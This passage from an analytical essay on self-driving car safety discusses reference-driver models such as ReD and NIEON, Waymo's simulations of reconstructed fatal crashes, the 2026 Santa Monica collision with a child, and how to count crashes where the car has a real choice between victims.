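4. **Choice of evasive action.** It considers a limited number of plans that combine braking, steering and acceleration. It prefers plans that avoid a collision or lower the impact speed, but also ones that keep the car in its lane, maintain its speed and avoid harsh control movements.
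5. **Movement.** Moving the foot between the accelerator and the brake takes 0.2 seconds, during which the car neither accelerates nor brakes noticeably.

In one simulation, two cars are travelling at 54 km/h with a gap of 1.5 seconds, and the front car brakes hard. The model takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking and another 0.6 seconds for surprise to reach the threshold. The pedal change adds 0.2 seconds, so the model starts braking after 1.4 seconds. The self-driving car in the worked example has a total delay of 0.2 seconds, the same as the pedal change.

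Schumann and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand to fit human behaviour in two kinds of conflict. They then tested it with the same parameters on a third, in which a car turns right into the driver's path. Its median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator. This is good evidence that the model captures something general about attentive drivers, although there were only 26 human responses for each version of the scene.

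When an oncoming car drifted across at a medium angle, most human participants crashed, and the model collided in 82.3% of runs. Letting the model consider ten times as many plans reduced the collision rate to 51.6%. A version that predicted a single path for the other car avoided every crash by swerving left early, but this worked only because the oncoming car never turned back. If it had, the swerve could have caused a collision.

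So a collision that the reference driver can't avoid may still be physically avoidable. A developer who excused every crash that the reference driver also has would be accepting human limits on planning and pedal use in a machine that doesn't have them.

### A pass mark or a training signal?

Waymo says it uses ReD "to assess the Waymo Driver's ability to avoid crashes". It has released the research code for non-commercial use, including benchmarking. No developer appears to have said publicly that it trains a driving policy against ReD, NIEON or a similar model.

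Related models have been used, or proposed for use, in ways closer to the driving software. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), models of human collision avoidance control the simulated driver behind a Waymo car, so the driver brakes or swerves after a realistic delay. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* proposes using measures of surprise during development and in the onboard system. Neither use involves rewarding a policy for doing better than a reference driver.

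Engineers could try it by scoring each action a as

reward = H_ref − H(a),

where H(a) is the harm the action causes and H_ref the harm the reference driver would have caused in the same scene. But H_ref is the same for every action, so subtracting it doesn't change which action scores best. The policy would simply learn to minimise H, as it would without the reference driver.

Engineers could instead penalise only harm above the reference level. In the worst version of the worked example, a reference driver who began braking after half a second would hit the pedestrian at about 38 km/h. If engineers measured harm by impact speed, hitting her at 24 km/h, the cyclist at 35 or the wall at 35 would fall below that level and incur no penalty, so the training would not favour any of the three over the others.

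A reference driver therefore can't replace a measure of harm. ReD has its own measure of harm, the relative speed at impact, which doesn't distinguish a pedestrian from a lorry. Schumann and colleagues tested it with only one other vehicle at a time, so their results give no guidance on choosing between people. The published model also doesn't yet represent how drivers perceive someone crossing from the side, as the pedestrian in the worked example does.

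### Sixteen conflicts in Chandler

Scanlon and colleagues tested both Waymo's system and NIEON on reconstructed fatal crashes. The sample comes from a study by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) of fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo operates. Axios' *Waymo study* (2021) reports 72 reconstructed crashes.

The 2026 paper covers a small part of that sample. In a simulator, the researchers put Waymo's system in the place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous action. They excluded cases in which another vehicle struck that driver from behind. The car entered a conflict in 16 simulations.

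| Result in the 16 conflicts | Waymo's system | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions prevented | 12 | 10 |
| Collisions remaining | 4 | 6 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

NIEON made five of its six remaining collisions less severe. The researchers report that Waymo's system had a lower risk of serious injury than NIEON in every conflict. All four have published as Waymo staff, so Waymo was testing its own product against its own model.

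NIEON, a model of an attentive human who brakes and steers competently, removed most of the danger even in crashes that had killed someone. This supports De Freitas and colleagues' view that developers should work on avoidance first. Some of the benefit came from milder impacts. If all 16 conflicts started with the same risk, the four collisions that Waymo's system couldn't prevent kept about 28% of that risk on average, compared with 43% for the six that NIEON couldn't prevent.

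The sample is too small for a reliable estimate of how often harm remains. Four collisions in 16 conflicts is 25%, but the underlying share could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 52%. The difference of two collisions between the systems could also be due to chance. The conflicts came from fatal crashes in one city, so they are far more dangerous than the average emergency and can't show how often emergencies occur per kilometre.

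The published results don't show whether the car ever faced a dilemma, where it could have spared one person by endangering another. A different manoeuvre might have prevented some of the four remaining collisions. In others, every manoeuvre might have led to a collision with the same vehicle.

### A child outside a school

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she had got out of a car queued on the other side of the road and run across in front of the Waymo, behind a large SUV. She reported minor injuries.

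Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the company's car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph (27 km/h) to under 6 mph (10 km/h). It also says Waymo's "peer-reviewed model" shows that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h). The statement doesn't name the model or give its assumed reaction time and braking force. The model seems more likely to be NIEON than ReD, given the gap in how ReD perceives pedestrians.

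If both drivers braked at 8 m/s², the difference between 6 and 14 mph means the human started braking only about a quarter of a second after the car. That is fast for a human, so Waymo's comparison may well be fair to people on reaction time.

The approach speed is harder to defend as a neutral assumption. Waymo compared its car with a human "in this same situation", presumably one also driving at 17 mph. A careful parent who knew the school might have been driving more slowly. The NTSB confirmed that the car was travelling at 17 mph where the limit was 25, but the crash happened about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a 15 mph zone.

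Waymo's figures can be used to estimate what would have happened at a lower speed. With constant braking, the distance needed to slow from 17 to 6 mph is proportional to 17² − 6², or 253, and the distance needed to stop from 15 mph is proportional to 15², or 225. So if the car had been travelling at 15 mph and started braking at the same point with the same force, it would have stopped before reaching her. The margin is small, and the estimate ignores the time the brakes take to build up pressure.

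In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, when children were around. Police said the girl it struck had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*.

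The NTSB's preliminary report gives no impact speed or probable cause. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, a later Reuters story, mentions NHTSA's investigation but reports no outcome. Neither agency has published findings that confirm Waymo's figure of under 6 mph or its comparison with a human driver.

The collision is the closest real case to the pedestrian in the worked example, and nothing in the official accounts suggests that the car had to choose between victims. The car needed to brake quickly and, arguably, to approach more slowly. A policy learns to do both from how heavily its training penalises hitting a pedestrian relative to losing a few seconds, so this case doesn't need a separate objective either.

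### Counting the cases with a real choice

Waymo reports that its cars are in crashes causing serious injury or worse 92% less often than its human benchmark. This supports the claim that better driving prevents most harm, but a crash rate doesn't show which of the remaining injuries the car could have shifted to someone else.

Companies could use their own logs to find out how often the choice of trajectory determines who is injured. For every serious conflict, reviewers would start when the sensors could first have detected the danger, calculate every trajectory the tyres allowed, and simulate how the people nearby might have reacted. They would then sort the conflicts into three groups: those with a harmless escape, those in which every trajectory would probably injure the same person, and those in which different trajectories would injure different people. Only the third group requires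 a judgement about whose injury counts for more. Simulating the same conflicts from three seconds earlier would show how many a slower approach would have prevented.

If reviewers found no real choice between victims in 200 million miles, they could be 95% confident only that such choices occur less than once in about 67 million miles. But Americans drive roughly three trillion miles a year, so if self-driving cars did all of that driving, a rate just below the limit would still mean about 45,000 such choices a year.

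Testing the statistical trolley argument requires different data. Companies would have to publish injury counts separately for passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and people in other vehicles, along with how much their cars drive near each group. They could also report how much room the cars leave beside cyclists and lorries before and after a software update. Injuries are rare enough that detecting a difference in a single fleet might take years, but researchers could detect a change in passing distance within days and estimate its effect on risk.
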